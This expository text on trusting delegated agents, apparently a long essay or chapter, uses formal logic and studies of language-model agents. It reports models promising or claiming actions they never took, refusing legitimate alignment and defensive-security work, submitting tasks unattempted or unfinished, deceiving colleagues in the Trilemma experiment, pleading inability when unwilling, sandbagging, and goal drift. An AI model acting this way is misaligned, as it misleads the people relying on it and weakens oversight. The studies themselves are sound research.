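Unlike a BDI agent, a language-model agent may say it can do a job without having a stored belief that it can. X can still test such statements by asking the agent for its percentage chance of success before each job and comparing these estimates with the results. An estimate given after the work starts comes too late to help X decide whether to delegate.

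### Competence at one task and another

Competence depends on the task, and a language-model agent's competence can vary considerably between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers the coding agents that the company's researchers use. EconoTimes relayed its main estimates in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between August 1 and October 18, agents working without human intervention succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce models, for problems. They succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run a finished model and serve it to users.

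A research group that relied on an average of the two figures would misjudge both kinds of work, checking the monitoring too often and relying too much on the serving code. Similarly, Y's record at checking the arithmetic on invoices is weak evidence about its ability to spot a forged letterhead.

OpenAI's estimates also depend on how it judged success. Its earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), describes the method it used for January to July. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded at what researchers asked of them. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, sorted them by how long a person would probably need, and excluded cases where the classifier was uncertain. If those cases were mostly failures that were hard to recognise, excluding them made the agents look better than they were. OpenAI updated its method before November, so the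 later estimates may follow somewhat different rules.

The September report also shows that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. An agent that succeeds when someone corrects it may fail at a job delegated overnight, while X is asleep. The November estimates are more useful here because they count only unaided success. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

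According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents over those months. Records of delegated work generally have this problem because trustors choose what to delegate. If X learns that Y is bad at handwritten invoices and stops sending them, Y's success rate rises even though Y has not improved. The rate depends on both Y's competence and X's skill at choosing jobs for it.

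Researchers can avoid this problem by giving every agent the same tasks, but then they need a good test of success. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared two such tests. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken, worked on issues in software projects. Automatic scoring put its average success rate at 38% (±19 percentage points). METR also reviewed whether a project could accept the agent's code as it stood, and marked a submission as complete only if it had none of several faults, including missing core functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and code that was hard to maintain. METR concluded that the automatic scores overestimated what the agent could do.

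In Herzig and colleagues' terms, the agent was capable of writing code for the issue. Whether it had the power to achieve the goal depends on whether the goal was code that passes the tests or code that a maintainer can use. X should therefore state its goal before asking how competent Y is. For example, "Check the invoices" might mean producing a list of suspicious ones, or a list that the accounts department can act on without redoing the work.

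A model can score poorly because the test is faulty. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a popular set of programming tasks for comparing models, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If no correct answer can pass a broken task, a perfect programmer would score only about 70%, and anyone who saw only the score would wrongly attribute the missing 30 points to a lack of skill.

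### What an average success rate hides

Even a fair test can give a misleading average. Suppose 10 of X's 500 invoices are faulty. A program that approves everything is right about 490 of them, or 98%, but is useless to X. X needs to know how likely Y is to catch all 10. If Y catches each faulty invoice with a probability of 99%, and its misses are independent, that chance is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. With 50 faulty invoices, it drops to about 61%, even though Y is just as good at checking each one.

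A different problem appears when X gives an agent the same job repeatedly. Language-model agents often take different steps on the same task, because the model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random. Suppose X has 100 clients' accounts to check every night, and Y and Z each get 60 right on average. Y has a 60% chance of getting each account right on any night, while Z always gets the same 60 right and fails on the other 40. A test that runs each agent once on every account would give both a score of about 60%, so it would not show this difference.

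To see the difference, X has to repeat the test. If $p_i$ is the agent's chance of success on task $i$, and there are $n$ tasks, the expected share of tasks on which it succeeds $k$ times out of $k$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,k}$$

assuming that the runs are independent. For $k=1$ this is the ordinary average. For $k=5$ it is still 60% for Z, but for Y it is $0.6^5$, or about 8%. Y will probably have let down 92 of the 100 clients at least once by the end of the working week.

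The remedies differ too. X can have Y run the job several times, because the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is $1-0.4^5$, or about 99%. This helps only if X can recognise a good result. Repeating the job doesn't help with Z's 40 bad accounts, so X should find out which ones they are and send them elsewhere.

A single demonstration is weak evidence of power, which in dynamic logic requires every possible execution to end well. If Y checks the invoices once and flags every faulty one, X learns that at least one possible execution ends well, which proves capability. X has to see many runs under similar conditions before it can say much about power.

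How competent the trustee appears also depends on how reliable X needs it to be. METR measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete with a given likelihood, generally 50% or 80%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from such benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their agents' real work. At 80% success, an extrapolation for September 1 gave 26.7 hours, which Naam calculated to be 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, putting that estimate at about 12 minutes. In October, however, OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An employer who can accept failure about half the time could therefore give them tasks of that length, while one who needs 80% success would have to keep to very short tasks.

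Naam blames the gap on benchmarks, which favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. He also lists the objection that some tasks may be impossible. If nobody could finish 15% of the jobs that researchers hand over, even a flawless agent would succeed only 85% of the time, and an ordinary one could fall below 80% on quite short tasks. Part of the agent's apparent unreliability would then come from trustors who set impossible tasks.

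## Willingness to do the task

An agent can be able to do a job and still not do it. Suppose X trusts Y to check 500 invoices overnight. Y has the right software and complete files, and caught every faulty invoice on its last ten jobs for X, so X is right that Y is competent. But Y decides to spend the night on a better-paid job for someone else, which X did not expect, and in the morning X finds all the invoices untouched.

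### Disposition and willingness

For a simple tool such as a nightly script, a belief about *disposition* (that it will in fact do what X needs) is enough. An agent Y that decides whether to do the job might prefer another offer or be put off by late payment, so X also needs a belief about its *willingness*. Castelfranchi and Falcone write that trust in such an agent "requires modelling the mind of the other".

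Without such a model, X could still rely on Y's record. If Y has checked the invoices on each of the last 30 nights, X can expect it to check them tonight. Such a belief about Y's disposition is often a good one, but it is likely to fail when Y's reasons change, for example because X has just paid a bill late or another client has offered Y double the pay. A trustor with some idea of why Y took those jobs would foresee the problem.

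### Present and conditional intention

Herzig and colleagues define intention with two operators. $\mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\,\varphi$ means that agent $j$ is going to do $\alpha$ and that $\varphi$ will be true afterwards. $\mathrm{Pref}_j\,\varphi$ means that $j$ prefers $\varphi$ to be true. An occurrent intention is a preference for acting here and now:

$$\mathrm{OccIntends}(j,\alpha) \overset{\mathrm{def}}{=} \mathrm{Pref}_j\,\mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top$$

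The symbol $\top$ stands for a statement that is always true, so the formula places no condition on the outcome. Y can intend to check the invoices even if it will miss half the faulty ones.

An intention to act at some point has a different form, $\mathrm{Pref}_j\,\mathrm{Eventually}\,\mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top$. If Y only intends to process the invoices at some point, this second formula is true of Y and the first is not, so X can't rely on Y to process them before the payment run. Preference is also all-or-nothing here, a simplification that rules out degrees of willingness.

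X often has to choose a contractor before there is any job to form an intention about. For this case there is a conditional version, of the same form as conditional capability:

$$\mathrm{CondIntends}(j,\alpha) \overset{\mathrm{def}}{=} \mathrm{Henceforth}\,(\kappa \rightarrow \mathrm{OccIntends}(j,\alpha))$$

Herzig and colleagues find the condition $\kappa$ harder to specify here than for capability and power, because many different reasons can each be enough to make an agent willing, and none of them is necessary. They write out two possibilities. In the first, $j$ believes that the trustor $i$ wants it to act:

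$$\kappa \overset{\mathrm{def}}{=} \mathrm{Bel}_j\,\mathrm{Pref}_i\,\mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top$$

In the second, which they call obedience, $j$ believes that it is obliged to act:

$$\kappa \overset{\mathrm{def}}{=} \mathrm{Bel}_j\,\mathrm{Oblig}\,\mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top$$

These can come apart. Say Y has a contract to check X's new invoices every night. One evening X's usual message gets lost, and Y concludes that X doesn't want a check. An obedient Y does the work anyway, because the contract still binds it. If Y's willingness depends on what it thinks X wants, X can no longer count on it that night. Now suppose X asks Y to go through last month's invoices too, which the contract doesn't cover. Here the Y that responds to X's wishes will intend to do it, while X has no such assurance about the obedient one. (Either might still act for some other reason. The formula promises an intention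 when $\kappa$ is true and is silent when $\kappa$ is false.)

Both conditions are about what Y believes, and Y can be mistaken. A forged request that Y believes came from X would make Y as willing as a real one.

### Occurrent and dispositional trust

Putting the pieces together gives a full definition of trust in an action here and now. Agent $i$ has *occurrent trust* in $j$ to do $\alpha$ for the goal $\varphi$ when

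$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{OccTrust}(i,j,\alpha,\varphi) \overset{\mathrm{def}}{=}\;& \mathrm{Pref}_i\,\mathrm{Eventually}\,\varphi \\
&\wedge\; \mathrm{Bel}_i\,\neg\mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\bot \\
&\wedge\; \mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\,\varphi \\
&\wedge\; \mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{Pref}_j\,\mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top
\end{aligned}$$

The lines give $i$'s goal and then its beliefs about $j$'s capability, power and intention.

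*Dispositional trust* is trust in what $j$ would do if the occasion arose. Each belief gets its own condition, written here as $\kappa_C$ for capability, $\kappa_P$ for power and $\kappa_I$ for intention:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{DispTrust}(i,j,\alpha,\varphi) \overset{\mathrm{def}}{=}\;& \neg\mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{Henceforth}\,\neg\mathrm{Pref}_i\,\mathrm{Eventually}\,\varphi \\
&\wedge\; \mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{Henceforth}\,(\kappa_C \rightarrow \neg\mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\bot) \\
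&\wedge\; \mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{Henceforth}\,(\kappa_P \rightarrow \mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\,\varphi) \\
&\wedge\; \mathrm{Bel}_i\,\mathrm{Henceforth}\,(\kappa_I \rightarrow \mathrm{Pref}_j\,\mathrm{Does}_{j:\alpha}\top)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is now weaker. X need not have any invoices to check today, as long as it doesn't rule out ever having that goal.

Herzig and colleagues prove that dispositional trust turns into occurrent trust once $i$ actually has the goal and believes that all three conditions hold. In the step for intention, X believes that from now on, whenever $\kappa_I$ holds, Y intends to do the check. "From now on" includes the present, so X believes that if $\kappa_I$ holds now, Y intends it now. X also believes that $\kappa_I$ holds now. If X draws the obvious conclusion from these beliefs, it believes that Y intends to do the check.

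If $\kappa_I$ is the first of the two conditions above, X has to believe that Y believes that X wants the work done. Y can support this belief by acknowledging the request. Even if Y replies only "Request received", X can infer that Y will do the job if X already knows that Y takes on whatever it thinks X wants.

The converse doesn't hold, since Y may have agreed to tonight's job as a one-off. Herzig and colleagues also point out a gap in the definition. If Y can reach the archive only on weekdays and is willing to work for X only at weekends, X could know this and still have dispositional trust in Y, even though Y will never check an invoice. They suggest closing the gap by also requiring that $i$ not rule out having the goal at a time when all three conditions hold.

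### What language-model agents refuse and leave out

X has to infer a language-model agent's intentions from what the agent writes and does, and what it writes is weak evidence. *Empty Commitments* (2026) gave four models requests such as setting a reminder, but no tools to carry them out. In 37.2% of responses the model promised something it could not deliver, and in another 8.7% it reported an action that had never happened. An agent that writes "I'll have the invoices checked by six" may therefore have no plan to check them.

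*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused. Their refusals depended more on the purpose of the research, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves, than on the kind of work involved. When the models worked without a user, they often submitted the task as finished without attempting it. After two or three automatic reminders, some reconsidered whether the work was harmful and then did it.

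Souly and colleagues also encountered refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format some text because the text described their test scenarios. It refused another job until a researcher added a file explaining why the research was important. The Opus preview refused that job even with the file.

In the logic's terms, the explanation made $\kappa$ true for one model but not the other. Explaining can also make refusal more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied requests for help defending computer systems and found that models refused 43.8% of those about making a system harder to attack. Models refused more often when users said they were authorised, possibly because attackers say the same thing.

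Agents also leave work undone without refusing. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su et al., 2026) tested five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks in areas such as finance, logistics and manufacturing. As the tasks grew about sixteenfold, the average share of sub-goals completed fell from 90.4% to 46.8%. Of the final answers that failed on the largest tasks, 54% were submitted when the agent had completed less than a quarter of the sub-goals and still had more than half of its permitted tool calls left, compared with 2.4% on the smallest tasks. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted after finishing 11 of 81 required pages and using about a tenth of its allowance. When asked in a neutral message to confirm, it submitted again.

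An agent that starts a job and drops it can look unwilling, though it may have lacked persistence instead. Leaving work unfinished can also be correct. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) includes a task in which one of five invoices has no contract. The agent must suspend that invoice under the rules, so it is right to stop at 80%, even though its goal is 100% completion and it could reach that with a forbidden tool.

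### Trading one demand against another

An agent may also be willing to do a task only if it doesn't have to sacrifice something else. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a situation in which every option requires such a sacrifice. Four employees of a simulated company each have a personal agent, and the agents decide who works on which job. One job pairs a data scientist with Bob, an engineer, and the other pairs a data scientist with Dan, a product manager. The two data scientists, Alice and Carol, both want to avoid Bob because he has repeatedly harassed colleagues. They have said so only in private messages, which their agents can read.

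Alice tells her agent to handle the matter without waiting for her approval. The system prompt forbids revealing anything she has shared privately, and Dan's agent keeps asking anyone who turns down a job for the real reason. Alice's agent can give a false or misleading reason, disclose the real one, decline to explain, or give in and put Alice with Bob. Carol's agent is in the same position.

Taraz and colleagues ran this ten times with each of seven open-weight models (models whose parameters are public), which gives 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob:

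| What the 135 agents did | Number |
|---|---|
| Made a false claim, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other job | 41 |
| Made no false claim, but passed off some other true fact as the real reason | 66 |
| Did neither | 28 |

One hundred and seven agents misled their colleagues without being told to. In 20 of the 41 cases of false claims, the agent had already acknowledged in its reasoning that the claim was false.

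The team properly staffed both jobs in only 16 of the 70 runs. Competence wasn't the obstacle, since Alice and Carol were both better prepared for the job with Bob and either could have accepted it. The team staffed both jobs in all five runs where only one of the two agents held out, but in just 11 of the 65 runs where both did.

Whether these agents were unwilling depends on who is trusting them. Dan wants the jobs filled, so to him Alice's agent is an able colleague that won't cooperate, but it may be doing what Alice wants. The condition "Y believes that X wants it done" can be true for one X and false for another, so an agent with several parties to satisfy can be willing to do what one of them wants at another's expense.

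Confidentiality instructions led more agents to keep the secret, but also led more of them to deceive someone. Of the 140 agents, 71% disclosed the wish to avoid Bob when the instructions did not mention confidentiality, compared with 29% under the standard confidentiality instruction and 1% under a stronger one. The share of agents that did not deceive anyone fell from 38% to 20% under the standard instruction and 21% under the stronger one. These results come from a single scenario designed to have no good way out, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents would behave like this in an ordinary office.

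### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

In the logic, an agent that is capable of an action and intends to do it will do it, or at least attempt it. If Y did nothing, X can conclude that Y lacked capability or intention, but can't tell which. A careless report is just as ambiguous, because Y may be unable to spot the errors or may not have bothered to look.

X could ask Y for the reason, but agents sometimes claim to be unable to do something when they are unwilling. In a variant of the experiment by Taraz et al., a colleague named George asked whether Alice was free at four o'clock, shortly before Bob proposed a meeting at that time. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting for Alice, cited George's slot as a fixed commitment in 8 of 10 runs. To test whether the slot was really fixed, the researchers removed only Alice's wish to avoid Bob. The agents then usually offered to move George's slot.

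This suggests a general method: change something that affects only willingness, or only ability, and see which change produces the work. X could offer Y better terms with the same files, or the same terms with cleaner files. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, did something close to the first. They asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, for an essay of 1,000 words and got 326. With an added instruction to be exhaustive they got 988, so length was not beyond it. (They also raised the randomness of its output, which muddies the comparison a little.)

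An agent that seems unwilling to do a task may prove willing once its ability improves. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still open, and 219 because it reached the limit on actions. The main cause was poor planning rather than laziness. The agents had not found a route to a solution, and two models could usually carry out a safe plan once they had one.

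The method fails if several things change at once. Liu and colleagues reran 50 of their finance tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program, and the model's success rate rose from 18% to 84%. It was evidently able to do most of the tasks it had failed. But the new program had different tools and managed the model's working memory differently, so the result doesn't show that the model had been unwilling before.

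X also needs a way to recognise an attempt. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", where trying means that aiming at the task best explains its output. They test for trying by checking that the output changes when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stays the same when the change is irrelevant. For example, X might alter the amount on a correct invoice so that it no longer matches the order, and alter only the typeface on another. If Y reports a problem with the first and not the second, it is probably trying. If it reacts to altered amounts but gets foreign currencies wrong, it is trying and failing. Harding and Sharadin would discard the outputs that are not attempts and judge ability on the rest, with less confidence the fewer remain.

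A Y that approves everything, regardless of what X changes, is not trying in this sense. It might be unwilling, or it might be unable to open the files. To find out which, X would still have to vary the terms and the files separately.

An agent that hides its ability is harder to catch. Clinicians who suspect a patient of faking a memory problem use questions with a fixed set of answers. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score about as well as chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knows them and is avoiding them. X could show Y 100 pairs of invoices, one faulty in each pair, and ask Y to pick the faulty one. Guessing would get about 50 right. If Y got only 20, X should suspect that Y can tell them apart.

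In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on questions with ten possible answers. None scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing in any of four subjects. One mostly picked answers from the middle of the list, whether or not they were right. When Cacioli instead asked for the least likely answer, two of the models scored far below chance, as low as 2.4% in one case. These two could avoid correct answers, but didn't take "underperform" to mean that. A score far below chance is therefore a reason to suspect deliberate underperformance, which an ordinary low score doesn't rule out.

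Retraining is more powerful. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the full performance of models that had been hiding their ability. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that an agent had been hiding its ability. X has no access to another firm's model and can only vary the job and the terms.

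## Persistence until the task is done

Suppose Y accepts the 500 invoices at ten in the evening and intends to check them, at about a minute each. At one o'clock Y's owner sends it an urgent job. Y switches to that job and leaves the last 320 invoices unchecked. X was right that Y could do the work and intended to, but X also needed that intention to last until morning.

Persistence matters more in longer tasks. If Y has a 5% chance of dropping its task in any hour, and the hours are independent, it persists to the end of a one-hour job 95% of the time, but to the end of an eight-hour job only $0.95^8$, or about 66%, of the time. A trustor that had only given Y short jobs could easily miss the problem.

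The persistence belief on Castelfranchi and Falcone's list is X's belief that Y's intention is not threatened by a serious conflict or an unpredictable character. Y would have a conflict if, for instance, it also worked for a supplier whose invoices it ought to reject. X can check for conflicts beforehand by asking who else Y works for, and can withhold that supplier's invoices from Y. Unpredictability only shows up over many jobs, and X can deal with it by giving Y short jobs or having Z standing by.

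The logical definition of occurrent trust has no condition for persistence, since it only requires X to believe that Y intends the action here and now. How much this omits depends on the action $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is the whole night's checking, treated as a single step, Y cannot change its mind partway through, so the definition implicitly assumes persistence. If $\alpha$ is checking one invoice, X trusts Y to check the first invoice, but this implies nothing about the next.

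Dispositional trust accounts for persistence better. Let $\alpha$ be "check the next invoice" and let the condition $\kappa_I$ be that Y believes X wants this done. X then expects Y to intend each check in turn for as long as $\kappa_I$ holds. This is a kind of persistence, and $\kappa_I$ specifies what would end it. But it is a strong belief for X to hold, because it implies that no urgent job from Y's owner could ever interfere. It also doesn't specify when Y *ought* to stop.

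### The persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), made the conditions for dropping a goal the centre of their theory of intention. Their basic notion is the *persistent goal*. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, define it in a slightly revised form, which in the notation used so far comes to

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{PGoal}(y,p,q) \overset{\mathrm{def}}{=}\;& \mathrm{Bel}_y\,\neg p \\
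&\wedge\; \mathrm{Goal}_y\,\mathrm{Eventually}\,p \\
&\wedge\; \big[\mathrm{Goal}_y\,\mathrm{Eventually}\,p\big]\ \mathrm{Until}\ \big[\mathrm{Bel}_y\,p \,\vee\, \mathrm{Bel}_y\,\mathrm{Henceforth}\,\neg p \,\vee\, \mathrm{Bel}_y\,\neg q\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Let $p$ be "every faulty invoice has a flag". On the first line, Y believes that $p$ is not yet true. On the second, Y wants $p$ to become true at some point. On the third, which adds persistence, Y keeps wanting $p$ until it believes that $p$ is true, that $p$ will never be true, or that $q$ is false.

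The letter $q$ stands for Y's reason for having the goal. An agent without this escape clause is "fanatically" committed and gives up the goal only when it has succeeded or success is impossible. For delegated work, the natural choice of $q$ is "X wants the invoices checked", so that Y stops if X cancels the job, whereas a fanatical Y would carry on.

An intention to act is then an agent's persistent goal of having done the action while believing throughout that it was doing it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If Y flags a forged invoice only because it misread the date, it has not carried out an intention to flag forgeries. According to *Cohen and Levesque*, a 1994 summary of the theory, agents with intentions must also keep track of whether their attempts succeed and be inclined to try again when they fail.

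All three exits depend on what Y believes, and Y can be wrong. If Y loses count and concludes that it has finished, it can stop at invoice 200 and still be persistent by this definition. This makes it harder to tell whether an agent that stops early lacks persistence, as in the GPT-5.6 Sol run in which the model submitted after 11 of 81 required pages. If the model's output treated the job as complete, the model failed to keep track of its progress, and a checklist might fix that. A model that recorded 70 pages as outstanding and submitted anyway would have a different fault.

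A persistent goal also doesn't oblige Y to tell anyone when it gives up. If the archive fails permanently at one in the morning, Y may correctly drop the job, and X finds out at breakfast, too late to call in Z. Levesque and colleagues discuss the same problem with two drivers, A and B, where A is leading B home. If A realises that it doesn't know the way, it has to abandon the goal of leading B, and their separate intentions don't stop A from speeding off.

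Their solution is a *joint* persistent goal. A partner who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible must then adopt the goal of making that fact known to both. They use this to explain why contracts normally name concrete deliverables. Each party has to satisfy the agreement and also be able to show the other that it has. They assume that the message can always get through. X would do well to ask for this kind of commitment, since an early "I can't" is much more useful to X than a late one.

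### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Agents can differ in what it takes to release them from an intention. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe three strategies with the same general form. An agent that intends to bring about $\varphi$ keeps the intention until some release condition holds:

- *Blind*: $\mathrm{Bel}\,\varphi$. The agent believes that it has achieved $\varphi$.
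- *Single-minded*: $\mathrm{Bel}\,\varphi \vee \neg\mathrm{Bel}(\mathrm{optional}\,\mathrm{Eventually}\,\varphi)$. The agent believes that it has achieved $\varphi$, or no longer believes that $\varphi$ is possible.
- *Open-minded*: $\mathrm{Bel}\,\varphi \vee \neg\mathrm{Goal}(\mathrm{optional}\,\mathrm{Eventually}\,\varphi)$. The agent believes that it has achieved $\varphi$, or no longer has $\varphi$ as a goal.

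"Optional" means that at least one of the possible futures contains $\varphi$.

Now suppose Y intends to check each of the 500 invoices in full against its order. At midnight it discovers that 250 of them are duplicates of the other 250. X only needs a flag on each duplicate, but Y could still check every copy in full. At three o'clock the supplier notices its mistake and deletes the copies from the archive, and after that nobody can check all 500.

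| Y's strategy | From midnight, with the copies in the archive | From three o'clock, with the copies gone |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Checks every copy in full | Keeps trying to open the deleted files |
| Single-minded | Checks every copy in full | Drops the intention to check all 500 |
| Open-minded | Drops the full checks, if all it wanted was to protect X's payments | Has already moved on |

Blind commitment can also lead an agent to false beliefs. Rao and Georgeff prove that, if no agent puts off an intention forever, a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to *believe* that it has succeeded, even when success is impossible. If Y cannot check all 500 invoices but must eventually finish and has no way of giving up, it will end the night by falsely reporting that it checked them all.

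Under single-minded commitment, Y may still have some originals to check when it drops its intention to check all 500 at three o'clock, but the strategy doesn't require it to form a smaller intention. Open-minded commitment saves the hours wasted on copies. But Rao and Georgeff's condition lets a goal change for any reason, so Y can also abandon the originals when its owner's urgent job comes in.

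They suggest mixing the strategies, for example in an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about the means. Such an agent may change its goal but sticks to a method once it has chosen one. As a trustor, X would usually want the reverse, an agent that keeps the goal and is willing to change the method. The goal that no faulty invoice gets paid is X's, and Y should not revise it, but Y is better placed than X to see that half of the full checks are pointless. X can partly achieve this by specifying the result and leaving out the procedure.

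Rao and Georgeff match "fanatical" commitment to a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true, not to a blindly committed agent, as the name might suggest. They match commitment with an escape clause to an open-minded agent.

### When persistence becomes stubbornness

Even an agent with sensible release conditions has to decide how often to check them. Suppose Y has ten hours to check 500 invoices, and checking an invoice and reviewing its plan each take one minute. If Y reviews the plan after every invoice, it gets through only 300 invoices by morning. If it never reviews the plan, it has no trouble on an ordinary night but wastes 250 minutes on the night of the duplicates. Reviews after every 50 invoices take at most ten minutes in total. If the copies are spread evenly through the pile, Y would notice them at the first review and avoid about 225 full checks.

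Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by moving tiles into holes while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter chooses. They compared *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that committing to a plan could improve an agent's performance.

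Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, replicated this in a richer Tileworld. The agent also had to maintain its fuel supply and build stockpiles, and it scored more for tiles that matched the shape of the hole. The experiment crossed 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change, and ran each combination 51 times for 80,000 clock ticks. One tick is the time the agent needs to move one unit. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before its plan was complete, while the least committed always stopped to consider any change it noticed.

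More committed agents tended to score higher, although beyond a certain point extra commitment made no further difference. The advantage of the most committed agent over the least committed one also depended on the speed of the world:

| Rate of change | *t* statistic for the difference in mean score | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | *P* < .15 |
| 5 | 3.15 | *P* < .0025 |
| 20 | 7.00 | *P* < .0005 |
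| 40 | 3.16 | *P* < .0005 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | *P* < .25 |

Pollack gives two reasons for the rise and fall. In a slow world, an agent has time to think and few new options to think about, so commitment saves little. As the world speeds up, each pause to think does more harm. But an agent in a fast world also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so ignoring a good opportunity does more harm too. At the fastest setting, both agents did badly.

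This does not support blind commitment. Pollack's agents screened out options that conflicted with their plans, except those that looked important enough to trigger an override, and two hundred and fifty duplicates ought to be important enough.

One could call an agent stubborn when it keeps an intention that it would have dropped had it stopped to think. This definition works in Tileworld, where there is only one score. It needs a further condition when agents have different owners, because Y might stop to think and rationally leave X's invoices for better-paid work. Y would then count as stubborn for staying, even though X would consider it unreliable for leaving. For X, the useful test is whether X would want Y to carry on if X knew what Y knows. X would want Y to turn down the better-paid job, but not to keep checking the copies.

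### Keeping a state and keeping an intention

Durante uses "persistence" to mean both steadiness of intention and the ability of autonomous software to keep an internal state during and after the task. A related feature, "vitality", is the ability to handle abnormal situations that would otherwise make the agent unstable and threaten that state.

An agent can have either sort of persistence without the other. A Y that loses its list of open jobs in a restart had a steady intention until then. A Y that leaves for better-paid work may still have perfect records of every invoice it abandoned. The first agent needs backups, and the second needs better terms or a penalty for leaving. Keeping a state after the task matters if X wants to ask next week why Y flagged one of tonight's invoices, but it doesn't help Y finish them.

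A backup of a BDI agent's state includes its intentions. In a language-model agent, the closest thing to a stored intention is often the instruction itself. The agent loses this state if the control program cuts out the instruction when shortening the model's input to save room. Even if the instruction stays in the input word for word, the agent can gradually stop acting on it.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

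Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, call this second failure *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to deviate from its assigned goal over time. They measured it as a departure from a neutral baseline in two situations. In one, the environment presented the agent with competing goals. In the other, the agent first pursued a different goal as a means to an end, and they tested whether it would return to its original goal. For example, Y might have to clear a backlog of approvals before starting the check, then keep approving instead of moving on to it. The runs extended beyond 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

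All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure, although some kept to their goals far better than others. Arike and colleagues then varied parts of the set-up to look for causes. They found evidence that as the text grows, agents become more prone to pattern-matching, which means continuing in the same manner as the existing text. If so, an agent's own earlier behaviour competes with its instructions, and that behaviour accumulates as the agent works.

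Newer agents resist direct pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, and recent models kept to that goal even under pressure to drift from it. But when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not return to the original goal.

This matters for delegation because agents hand each other half-finished work. Suppose Z checks the first 200 invoices, gradually starts approving everything, and passes the job to Y with a full log. X may have seen Y stay on task on dozens of nights when Y started the job itself, but that is little evidence of how Y will behave when it continues from Z's log. X could try giving Y only the original instruction and the unchecked invoices, though Y would then lose whatever was useful in the log.

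*Inherited Goal Drift* found that a model's ability to respect the *instruction hierarchy*, the ranking of whose instructions take precedence, is a poor predictor of its resistance to drift. Ambiguous prompts contributed to drift only sometimes.

Steadiness is not always good for the trustor, either. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that agents' inability to pursue a goal steadily over a long run currently limits the harm they could do by deception. If Y's real aim were to get one supplier's false invoices through, X would be better off if Y lost track of that aim.

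### Measuring commitment from behaviour

Since X cannot look up a language-model agent's intention, it would help to have a measure of commitment based on conduct alone. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, proposes one. It requires a model of the environment in which the agent chooses an action in each state and chance settles what happens next. For a state $s$ and a goal, let $P_{\max}$ be the probability of reaching the goal under the best possible choices from there on, $P_{\min}$ the probability under the worst, and $P_\pi$ the probability under the agent's actual policy $\pi$, its rule for choosing actions. The *intention quotient* is

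$$\rho_\pi(s) = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

The quotient is 1 if the agent does everything possible to reach the goal and 0 if it does everything possible to avoid it. The denominator is the agent's *agency*, the difference its choices can make. When agency is small, the quotient is weak evidence.

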